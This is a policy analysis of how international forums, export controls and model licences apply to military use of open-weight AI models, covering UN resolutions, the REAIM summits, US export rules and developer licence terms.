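The UN General Assembly first considered military AI at the session that opened in September 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Governments had previously discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. At that session, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), numbered 79/239. The draft had twenty-two original sponsors, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and the United States.

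The First Committee approved the text in November by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to the UN press service, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Iran, Saudi Arabia and Belarus were among those that abstained. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, encouraged states to keep discussing the subject, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons.

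The most important part of the resolution for open-weight models is its scope. The resolution covers AI "applied in the military domain" through eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", including "sale" and "procurement" but not publication. The sentence that defines this scope also excludes "artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

Meta trained and released Llama as a civilian product, so the resolution covers neither step. It does cover the work of the Chinese researchers who fine-tuned Llama on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, because they were developing a military capability. A lawyer could argue that developing ChatBIT includes training the model underneath it, which would bring Meta's work under the resolution retroactively because of what others did with Llama. The sponsors are very unlikely to have meant that. The question has no practical effect for now,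 because the resolution places no duties on companies. But diplomats tend to reuse such wording, and the question would matter if a later text with the same wording did impose duties on companies.

Proliferation appears once, when the resolution lists "proliferation to non-State actors" among the possible effects on security, next to arms races and miscalculation.

### What governments told the Secretary-General

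Thirty-one states and the EU sent their views by the April 2025 deadline. The United States did not, although it had sponsored the request. The replies fill much of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), a 151-page report by the Secretary-General, António Guterres.

None of the first twenty-five replies in alphabetical order, from Argentina's to Russia's, uses the term "open-source" or "open-weight". The diplomats had probably heard of the issue, because Reuters published its story on ChatBIT in the same month as the First Committee's vote, five months before the deadline. Several governments did write about dual-use or commercial technology in ways that are relevant to open models.

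| State | What it wrote | Bearing on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Terrorists and others could acquire AI "as AI technologies become more accessible" | Describes how an armed group might get a published model |
| South Korea | The "dual-use nature of AI technologies" could increase misuse by irresponsible actors | Applies to open and closed models alike |
| Japan | It is "extremely difficult in practice" to separate civilian from security technologies | Undercuts any rule that relies on the separation |
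| Norway | Commercial systems bring dependence on suppliers and "loss of control over updates" | A reason to prefer open weights |
| Indonesia | Companies should take responsibility for "monitoring, communicating and addressing the risks" of their products | A publisher can warn users but cannot monitor downloaded copies |
| Egypt | States have rights "to acquire AI and dual-use technologies" | A reason to oppose limits on release |
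| India | Regulation should focus on "applications and use, and not on the technology" | Would leave publication alone |

At least nine of the twenty-five, including France, Mexico, Pakistan and Russia, warn about AI reaching non-State actors. Most seem to mean military technology that an army loses, sells or gives away, as happens with rifles and missiles. But when a company publishes an open-weight model for civilians, a militia can download it as soon as an army can. The militia does not need to get it from an army, and there is no shipment to intercept. Greece comes closest to describing this, though it also writes of "diversion", which implies that somebody controlled the technology to begin with.

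Norway's concern pulls the other way. An open release that relieves its worry about dependence adds to Greece's worry about access.

The disagreement over access is harder to settle. Egypt wants states to reduce proliferation without "discriminatory export controls" or arbitrary international oversight. Indonesia opposes conditions that would keep poorer countries from getting AI, and Peru asks for both non-proliferation and fair access to technology. For these governments, a free model that runs on local hardware is one of the few ways to get advanced AI without a rich country's permission. They would probably see a rule against publishing strong models as aimed at them, even if it was meant to keep those models from militias.

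Chile and South Korea offer a compromise, in wording that evidently comes from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. Both want control and security measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from getting harmful AI capabilities "in the military domain". Chile adds that these measures should not undermine fair access to AI for other purposes. This compromise works for a product made only for soldiers, such as artillery-targeting software, but not for a general-purpose language model. Military and civilian users of such a model need the same file, so withholding it from a militia also means withholding it from hospitals and schools.

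Guterres was more direct in his own conclusions, calling the movement of civilian AI applications into the military domain "a growing cause for concern" and writing that the "inherently repurposeable nature of AI technologies" makes oversight and accountability difficult. Open-weight models are the easiest to repurpose, since a user needs neither the developer's consent nor its servers. Guterres did not single them out, though, and he proposed a mild remedy, urging states to "carefully examine the blurring of lines" between civilian development and military use. He also noted, in his summary of the governments' views, that no multilateral framework controls the proliferation of weapons that incorporate AI.

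### The 2025 resolution and the Geneva exchanges

Guterres recommended that the Assembly take steps towards a dedicated process on military AI, but the Assembly agreed only to hold a meeting. It did so in resolution 80/58, adopted on 1 December 2025 with 167 votes in favour and 5 against, according to the United Nations record. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* identifies the Netherlands and South Korea as the resolution's sponsors.

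According to the Arms Control Association, the five were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. In its reply to Guterres that April, Israel had mentioned its vote for the first resolution and encouraged states to discuss the subject. The United States had gone from sponsor to opponent in a year. It said it objected to global governance of AI in general, so neither its vote nor Israel's indicates a view on open models.

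Broad support for a general text may not carry over to a specific one. At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France, which had sponsored the general text in 2024, voted against it. The comparison is limited because nuclear command is unusually sensitive. But a clause on open-weight models would also address something that particular states care about, and it would probably reduce support.

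The informal exchanges that the Assembly had ordered took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to UNODA, they were held so that states could discuss the observations and conclusions in the Secretary-General's report, so any delegation could have raised his passage on repurposed civilian AI. The main published account, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), does not mention open-weight models, but it is a short news report and someone may have raised them without it being reported. Its examples are automatic targeting systems and software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and the only product it names is Maven, a contractor's system.

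The United States did not attend. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reports that Russia opposed anything binding and that participants reached no consensus, though most wanted further consultations. A ban on AI in targeting would apply equally to downloaded and purchased models. Information exchanges could be especially helpful for open models, since a government may be the only party that knows which ones its forces have adapted.

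South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to work out next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. At that session, UNODA was to give the First Committee a factual summary of the exchanges before the full Assembly's usual December votes.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, where it and 57 other countries agreed a short Call to Action. The United States and China both endorsed it. Israel took part but did not endorse it, and the hosts did not invite Russia. The Call to Action warns that armed forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too late, and may cause unintended harm if they adopt it too early, without enough research and testing. Open weights make it easier to adopt AI too early, because they shorten the time needed to obtain a model but not the time needed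 to test it.

The second summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action. About sixty countries endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. The Blueprint comes closest to addressing open-weight models in its wording on irresponsible actors, which Chile and South Korea later repeated to the Secretary-General.

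Spain held the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, though governments had expected it in September 2025. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, Pathways to Action. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles Reuters described include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. An army can apply all of these to any model, whatever its source, and none of them concerns the model's publisher.

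| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague Call to Action, 2023 | 58 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Launched it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 to 2, 5 abstentions | For | Did not oppose | Against |
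| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 to 5 | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
| A Coruña Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The summits have lost the endorsement of China and the United States, the two governments that matter most for open-weight models. Chinese and American companies publish most of the leading models, and the best-documented military users are the PLA and the US armed forces. France, where Mistral is based, did sign in A Coruña. The fall from about sixty endorsements to 35 may partly reflect a more demanding text, or reluctance to commit without the United States. The 35 were counted on the last day, and the number could still rise as more governments give their approval.

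Russia objects to the summits mainly because of who runs them. In its reply to Guterres, it called them "non-inclusive" and "divisive" gatherings organised by Western states, and complained that their documents ignore the views of others. The complaint is partly fair, since the hosts chose the guests. But Russia also rejects the concept of "responsible" use, and has opposed both Assembly resolutions, on which every UN member could vote.

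### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague and issued a revised version with other governments that November. The declaration sets out voluntary practices for armed forces, such as legal review, oversight by senior officials, training and testing. It applies to decision-support software as well as weapons.

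Two of its provisions would be hard for an army to meet with a downloaded model. Endorsing states should make sure their defence personnel can examine and audit the data sources and methods behind a military AI capability, but most publishers of open weights withhold the training data. States should also give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for those uses, but most of these publishers build general-purpose models. The drafters probably had in mind a system that a ministry commissions under a contract that can include both requirements.

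The declaration still had active supporters in spring 2025. Austria and Germany were jointly chairing its working group on oversight, Japan and Lithuania were urging other countries to join, and Israel had recently joined. The United States seems never to have formally withdrawn the declaration. But it voted against resolution 80/58, missed the Geneva exchanges and declined to sign in A Coruña, so it is unlikely to be recruiting new members. Without American leadership, the endorsing states can still keep to the declaration, but they will find it harder to extend it to new subjects.

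### Five regional consultations

Between the second and third summits, the REAIM hosts held five regional consultations, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, from May to December 2025. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the discussions. Afina attended all five and summarises them for the institute in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*.

Participants in every region raised the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to non-State armed groups, the dual-use nature of the technology and the security of supply chains. Afina judges that the risks they described had become more complex since a similar round of meetings in 2024. The meetings are better evidence of wide concern than the written replies to Guterres because they included governments that never sent him one, but they do not show which governments would accept limits on publication. South Korea and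 Spain, both REAIM hosts, paid for the study, which is a reason for some caution about its favourable view of the summits and, to a lesser degree, about its list of risks.

The participants' main remedy was closer and more structured contact with industry. They reasoned that companies shape military AI through design choices, data practices, testing and "post-deployment maintenance and support". This describes contractors well, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually makes these early choices without knowing that an army will use the model, and may provide no support afterwards. Governments could still invite Alibaba or Mistral to a meeting and ask how their models behave on military tasks.

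UNIDIR also ran an exercise in which participants decided what assurances they would want before buying three kinds of system: electronic-warfare equipment, drone swarms for surveillance, and decision-support software. A ministry can demand these assurances from a bidder, but when its engineers download a model, there is no bidder and the ministry has to produce the assurances itself.

The Latin American and Caribbean consultation also covered policing, border security and organised crime, to reflect the region's security conditions. It may be the best suited of the five consultations to discussing open-weight models, because criminal networks can download the same models as the armies fighting them.

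### The commission's advice

The Dutch government also set up the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit, to advise governments and others on short- and long-term measures. The commission published its report, Responsible by Design, in September 2025. Its central recommendation is that states and developers build legal and ethical requirements into military AI from the start and keep checking them throughout its life. It also wants humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

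The commission's advice on responsible design is sound for a system that an army orders, but an army that downloads a model gets it after most of the design is finished. Scale AI could choose the doctrine and law on which it fine-tuned Llama and limit who had access, but it could not change Meta's original training of the model. An army in that position can apply the advice only to the parts it adds: the fine-tuning data, the software around the model, and the rules for its users. It can also reject a base model as unsuitable, which is perhaps the most important design choice it has left.

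### Do technology-neutral principles already cover open models?

Many governments would reply that the forums don't need to mention open-weight models, because principles about lawful and responsible use apply to any software. India made this case most clearly when it asked for rules on applications and use. Japan warned that discussions which "problematize" particular AI technologies could have a chilling effect on civilian innovation. Wording that doesn't single out a technology also stays relevant for longer, and the CCW's definition of autonomous weapons has the same advantage.

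Suppose a brigade headquarters downloads a language model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it to summarise intelligence reports. International law applies in full, and the commander is as responsible for acting on a bad summary as he would be if a contractor had supplied the model. The staff can test the model as often as they like and can switch off their own copy. India is right on these points, and a special rule for open models would add nothing to them.

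Other principles are harder to meet. The brigade can define the model's use as summarising, but the model will also draft a target list if an officer asks for one, so the staff have to restrict it themselves. They can audit their own fine-tuning records, but not the trillions of words on which the publisher trained the model. A contractor might also refuse to open its data, but a ministry can at least make access a condition of the contract. Taken literally, the Political Declaration's provision on auditable data would rule out nearly all the well-known open-weight models except the few whose developers publish everything, such as the Swiss one, though no endorsing state seems to read it so strictly.

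The argument from neutrality does not hold for proliferation. Governments that call for measures to keep military AI from irresponsible actors assume that someone can still refuse access. The brigade can and should guard its fine-tuned version, which contains what the army added through training, but it cannot stop an armed group from downloading the base model from the same page. The publisher could have withheld the base model, but it is a civilian company. It falls outside the scope of resolution 79/239, and the Political Declaration addresses armies and ministries.

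The omission may be partly deliberate. Principles on use are about governments supervising their own forces, which most say they already do. A principle on release would divide states that fear armed groups from those that want cheap access to AI, and put both at odds with governments that have model companies to promote. General wording lets them all vote for the same text and decide for themselves whether the phrase "irresponsible actors" has any bearing on the open release of models.

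## Can export controls or licences govern weights that are already published?

Export controls determine who may receive a technology, so they hardly apply to published weights, which anyone can download, including hostile armies and militias. Governments can act before a developer publishes a model, and again when someone exports a weapon that uses it. Developers can also set terms for military use in their licences, but none is publicly known to have enforced such a term against an army.

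### The public-domain exemption

The general notes at the start of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempt public-domain technology and software from its controls. "In the public domain" means "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction.

The current lists date from December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The exemption seems stable, since a Global Affairs Canada guide based on the 2023 edition repeats the wording on technology, and US law still had a matching rule in August 2026. That rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), covers unclassified technology or software that someone has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples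 include posting on a public website, so an open download page on Hugging Face qualifies.

Published weights fall outside the US Export Administration Regulations, so the extra licence requirements for foreign military users do not apply to them. Nor do the requirements for organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. A PLA institute that could not lawfully buy an American processor could download Llama without anyone breaking these regulations.

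The words "without restrictions" give developers an odd incentive not to check who gets their models. A licence that forbids certain uses still lets people pass the file on, and the Commerce Department seems to treat models with such licences as published and therefore exempt. But a developer that allowed users to share a model only with approved recipients would probably lose the exemption, and might then need export licences for some foreign downloads.

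The United States controls some files even after they have been published online, including some encryption software and files ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. The government could write a similar rule for weights. However, gun files still circulate widely, so the rule might mainly deter law-abiding American publishers.

Wassenaar's 2022 lists also have no entry for general-purpose AI models. Even if members removed the exemption, they would have to agree on which models to list, and Russia could object.

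### The American rule of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the first American export control written for model weights, as part of a larger rule on AI chips called the AI Diffusion Framework. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, exporters would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if the developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The rule excluded open weights because the Commerce Department judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks.

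The department also exempted closed models that exceeded the threshold but were weaker than the best open model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. There was little point in guarding a model if a foreign army could download a better one. But each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models, so a Chinese publisher could have loosened American export controls by posting a good enough model.

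The threshold was so high that the exemption for open weights made little immediate difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 38% of the threshold amount of computing, and DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3%. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Computing power was a poor proxy for military interest, because the models that Chinese researchers and military units are known to have chosen were all far below the threshold.

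In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It issued new guidance on chips but did not replace the control on weights. For the next thirteen months, the United States had no export control aimed at model weights, open or closed.

### The directive to Anthropic in June 2026

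The next American control applied to one company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent it an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for particular items. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreign citizens who worked for Anthropic. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, officials cited a possible way round the models' cyber safeguards, and this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

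Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Both models were down worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, an argument against restrictions from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

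Lawyers doubted whether the department had this power. Anthropic's foreign customers never received the weights but sent requests to its computers and read the answers, and it is disputed whether such access counts as an export. A customer also went to court. Still, the letter worked in practice, because one company could turn off every copy its customers were using.

The day after the letter, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised it as a model that businesses anywhere could run on their own hardware. No letter could have stopped people from using it once they had copies. R Street argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight models, which is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show it because Zhipu must have been preparing GLM-5.2 long before 12 June. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so the directive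 may have denied some foreign users a real advantage for those 18 days.

### From a download to a drone sale

Suppose an American company publishes an object detector for traffic cameras. A foreign army downloads it, fine-tunes it on its own drone footage to recognise armoured vehicles, and installs it on an attack drone. The army's government then sells 200 of the drones to another country.

| Step | Wassenaar lists | US export law | Arms Trade Treaty |
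|---|---|---|---|
| The company posts the weights | Exempt, as public-domain technology or software | Exempt, as published | Does not apply to software |
| The army downloads them | Exempt | Exempt, even if the army is on the Entity List | Does not apply |
| The army fine-tunes them at home | No export, but the result is now military software | No export of the weights, but Americans who help may need approval | Does not apply |
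| The government sells the drones | Controls the drone and its software | May apply to American parts, but not to the published weights | Applies if the drone fits a listed category and the seller has joined |

Nobody needs an export licence for the first two steps, but the third changes the model's legal status. Wassenaar's munitions list covers software "specially designed or modified" to operate listed military equipment, which the army has now made. The army exports this controlled software if it sends the new weights abroad, for example by emailing them to an ally, but not if it keeps them in the country. This is true even though most of the new weights are close to the published values.

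If the army posts its version online, it is less clear whether the exemption applies. Wassenaar's software note is at the head of the dual-use list, but it exempts public-domain software from "the Lists", in the plural, which suggests that it covers munitions too. However, the index beside the definition of "in the public domain" refers to the munitions entry for technology but not the one for software. A government that wanted to punish such a release could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover military software, though it would probably rely on its secrecy laws anyway.

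American law also covers people who help with the fine-tuning. Under the State Department's arms regulations, an American engineer generally needs approval to help a foreign army develop a weapon, even using only public information. So the army can freely download an American company's model, but the company's staff would generally need approval to help fit it to a drone.

The sale itself is an ordinary arms export. Wassenaar's munitions list includes uncrewed aircraft designed or modified for military use, so a member state would require a licence for the drones whichever AI model they carried. Governments outside Wassenaar, including China's, apply their own laws, but China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. The United States signed that treaty without ratifying it, and Russia never signed.

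The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to refuse an export if they know the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. They must also assess other risks before approving a sale. The treaty lists eight categories of conventional arms. Larger armed drones can count as combat aircraft, but a small attack drone may fit none of the categories. States must cover at least the missile types in a UN register, which generally have a range of 25 kilometres or more.

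A more serious gap for AI is that the Arms Trade Treaty does not mention software. It covers parts and components, but only those exported in a form that lets the buyer assemble one of the listed weapons. Suppose a seller delivers drones that a pilot must guide to the target, and a year later sends new weights and code that let the drones find targets on their own. That update is controlled military software under the Wassenaar lists, but the treaty probably does not cover it, even though it could change the risk to civilians more than the original sale did.

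### Where controls could still work

Joe Khawam spent more than a decade as a US State Department lawyer and advised on export controls, according to Just Security's *Joe Khawam*. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), he accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a government can block something a user needs or attach conditions to it. Possible chokepoints include the moment of release, the hardware, the publishing company, and the finished weapon, though they differ a lot in how well they would restrain an army.

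A government can still control every copy of a model's weights if it acts before release. Congress or the Commerce Department could require a licence to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. An essay in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous, and proposes instead that developers match how they release a model to its risks. Both approaches require somebody to assess the model before publication. An export control also requires a check on who receives the model, which is of little use when anyone can download the weights.

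American licensing would not bind most of the leading publishers, because they are Chinese, but Beijing could restrict them. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI and also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the call for openness as settled policy and thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two aims. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. If it imposed them, foreign armies would lose their best source of new open models, but the PLA would keep its access.

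Export controls have a general weakness as a way to govern military AI. They distinguish foreign users from domestic ones, so even a perfectly enforced control would only determine which armies get a model, and those armies could then use it however they liked.

Chip controls look more promising than controls on published weights, but they do little about models small enough for a workstation or a drone. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. An army that wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits per weight needs about nineteen 80 GB processors just to hold the model, and customs officers can stop a shipment of processors.

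Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market in chips, and predicts that users will get round any single point of control. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in a public tender evidently thought a supplier could find them. Controls can still be useful even if some chips get through. If smuggled processors cost more and arrive late, an army has fewer of them, and the delay may matter when models improve every few months.

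An army can also rent computing power abroad. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes how Chinese organisations reached restricted American chips through cloud services, and finds that the Commerce Department lacks a clear legal basis for stopping them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such access. It had passed the House of Representatives when Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* was published. Such controls could hinder a foreign contractor that fine-tunes a large model on rented processors. They would matter less once the model is in service, because few armies would put their secrets on an adversary's servers.

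Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims, and argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. These firms can block criminals who use a hosted copy of an open model, but an army can run its own copy without them.

The US government could also punish the publisher. In July 2026, Uren thought the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, mainly to protect investment in American frontier models. A listed company has trouble buying American goods and technology, including chips. But Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 and still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Listing may have raised its training costs, but it may also have strengthened the commercial case for releasing its models, since free models can win foreign users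 who might hesitate to sign a contract with a blacklisted firm.

Some American lawyers would extend export controls to a model's answers. Another Just Security essay argues for this because a foreign user may get controlled technical information from a closed model without holding its weights. The supplier of a hosted model could comply by filtering its answers. When an army runs its own copy of an open model, the answers never cross a border, so there is no export to control.

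Controls work best on the finished weapon and on the engineers who help build it. A drone is a physical object with a known seller, and customs and licensing officials already handle arms sales. They could ask the seller how the targeting software was tested and whether future updates will need fresh approval. They could not stop an army from building its own drones, but they could make it harder for drones to spread, without having to prove where the weights came from.

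### What the licences forbid

A licence has one advantage over an export control, because it can apply to a user anywhere, including the publisher's own country. The main developers have made very different choices:

| Model | Licence | Term on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Meta's own licence and use policy | Prohibited, with exceptions for the United States and some allies |
| DeepSeek V3, original 2024 release | DeepSeek's own model licence | Prohibited |
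| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | MIT | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral's permissive releases, such as Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral's research releases, such as Large 2 | Mistral Research License | None specific to armies, but allows only research use |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a short use policy | None beyond compliance with the law |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let anyone use the files for any purpose, provided that they keep certain notices. An army that runs gpt-oss or Qwen3 on its own servers does not breach the licence simply because its use is military. Of the permissive publishers in the table, only OpenAI also asks users to comply with applicable law, and an army that believes its operations are lawful will assume that it meets this condition.

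Meta's policy lists "military, warfare" among the prohibited uses of Llama. In November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta kept the general ban but announced an exception for US national-security agencies and their contractors. It soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and EU institutions. Meta's licence now works rather like a private export control, because whether an army may lawfully use the model depends on its government's relations with Washington.

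The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, banned "military use in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such ban, and in March 2025 it released an updated V3 under the same licence. Chinese military units were soon asking for DeepSeek by name. Any unit that downloaded the original V3 breached its licence, but there is no public sign that DeepSeek objected.

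No developer is publicly known to have sued an army over a licence or forced one to stop using a model. Meta called the PLA's use of Llama unauthorised but is not publicly known to have taken further action. To enforce a licence, a developer must first discover the use, which usually happens on a closed network. It then needs a court with authority over a foreign military, and most states have at least some immunity from suits in other countries' courts. Even against its own government, an American copyright holder can generally seek only money, not an order to stop the use. Copyright also may not protect weights at all, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person.

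Licences probably have more effect on contractors. A company such as Scale AI or Lockheed Martin has lawyers, assets and other business with Meta, and would be reluctant to sell an army a product built on a breach of contract. Scale announced Defense Llama on the day Meta opened the model to national-security users, which suggests that the permission mattered to Scale. A licence that bans military use may therefore slow the most law-abiding suppliers while the armies that most worry the publisher ignore it.

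### The leverage of a closed supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how much more a supplier can do when its customer depends on a contract. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop these limits, even though it stood to lose the contract.

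The refusal had consequences because the department could not keep a copy of the model and ignore the terms. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to change over, which suggests that it could not easily replace them. The war with Iran, in which American forces reportedly used Claude, began within days of the order. Meta cannot put comparable pressure on an army that has downloaded Llama, because the army loses nothing by ignoring the terms.

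But the dispute also shows how a determined government can respond. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so the department had another supplier of frontier models. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors, potentially a bigger loss than the contract. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

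The dispute was partly about how the forces were using Claude, so even a closed supplier with a contract may not know enough to enforce it. The contract's limits may also be narrower than they sound. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, for example, did not rule out a system that recommends targets to an officer.

Chesterman argues that states keep strong powers over AI companies, while the companies decide what they build and when they release it. In February 2026, for example, one part of the US government punished Anthropic for restricting the American military, and in June another part ordered it to restrict foreigners. A company that keeps its model closed can impose conditions on an army, but its home government can also impose conditions on the company because it still controls the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up the ability to impose conditions on armies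 and, for models already released, largely escapes its government's conditions.

### UNIDIR's framework for companies

UNIDIR has tried to set common expectations for companies without relying on export law or each firm's licence. It published its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* on 29 January 2026, a week before the REAIM summit in A Coruña. UNIDIR describes the framework as a "voluntary guideline for industry actors", so it creates no legal duty and no penalty for companies that ignore it.

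The term "industry actors" is broad enough to include a company that publishes a general-purpose model, but UNIDIR's summary does not specify whether it does. The title more naturally refers to firms that knowingly supply armed forces, such as Scale AI when it built Defense Llama. DeepSeek or Alibaba could reasonably argue that they publish civilian models and are not in "the military domain".

UNIDIR could settle this with a sentence naming publishers of weights, though it would also have to adapt its advice to them. For example, it could advise them to test their models on military tasks before release, including the target recommendations that critics faulted in Scale's advertisement, and to publish the error rates with the weights. None of the licences in the table requires this, and the results would help an army decide whether to trust a downloaded model.

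## Do military uses of open-weight models need rules of their own?

Armed forces can obtain a published model without asking anyone, and export controls and licences do little to stop them. RSIS complained in 2025 that global AI forums pay too little attention to military uses of open-source AI. This lack of attention does not necessarily mean that such uses need separate rules.

The argument for separate rules is that open weights spread military capability to states and groups that would otherwise lack it, that nobody can withdraw a model after its release, and that existing rules depend on either a supplier that regulators can hold to account or a finished weapon that lawyers can review. If all this is true, existing rules don't adequately cover military use of open-weight models. Governments might still do better to extend the general rules on military AI than to write special ones.

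### Open weights spread military capability

UNIDIR has concentrated on armed groups. Its commentary *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published on 17 November 2026 during the CCW's Review Conference, examines the growing risk that malicious non-State actors will obtain open-source AI and why policy has not kept pace.

The institute had begun a research project on the subject fifteen months earlier. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), which announced the project, criticises earlier discussions for treating AI proliferation mainly as the diversion of autonomous weapons to armed groups. The researchers planned separate case studies of a group converting a commercial drone for combat and a group misusing an open language model. These routes require different amounts of computing power, data, skill and money, so a measure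 that blocks one may have no effect on the other.

Brookings, an American think tank, describes how armed groups could use AI to collect public data on possible targets, map people's habits and test an attack plan against likely countermeasures. But a hosted chatbot could do much of this too, so the case for separate rules depends on how much more these groups could do with open-weight models.

*Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, describes an episode that can support arguments for or against separate rules for open-weight models. OpenAI and Microsoft caught hackers linked to foreign governments using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and disrupted their operations. OpenAI pointed out that it could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. But NTIA noted that the hackers used closed models even though open ones were available. Open-weight models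 were much weaker then, so the hackers' choice is poor evidence of what they would do now.

Experts seem less sure that AI changes physical attacks than cyber ones. For the SIPRI report *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) asked specialists whether generative AI had introduced new threats. Nine of 14 thought so for the digital domain, but only three of 11 for the physical one. The sample was tiny, and the question left out object detectors, which probably matter more than chatbots to a group with drones.

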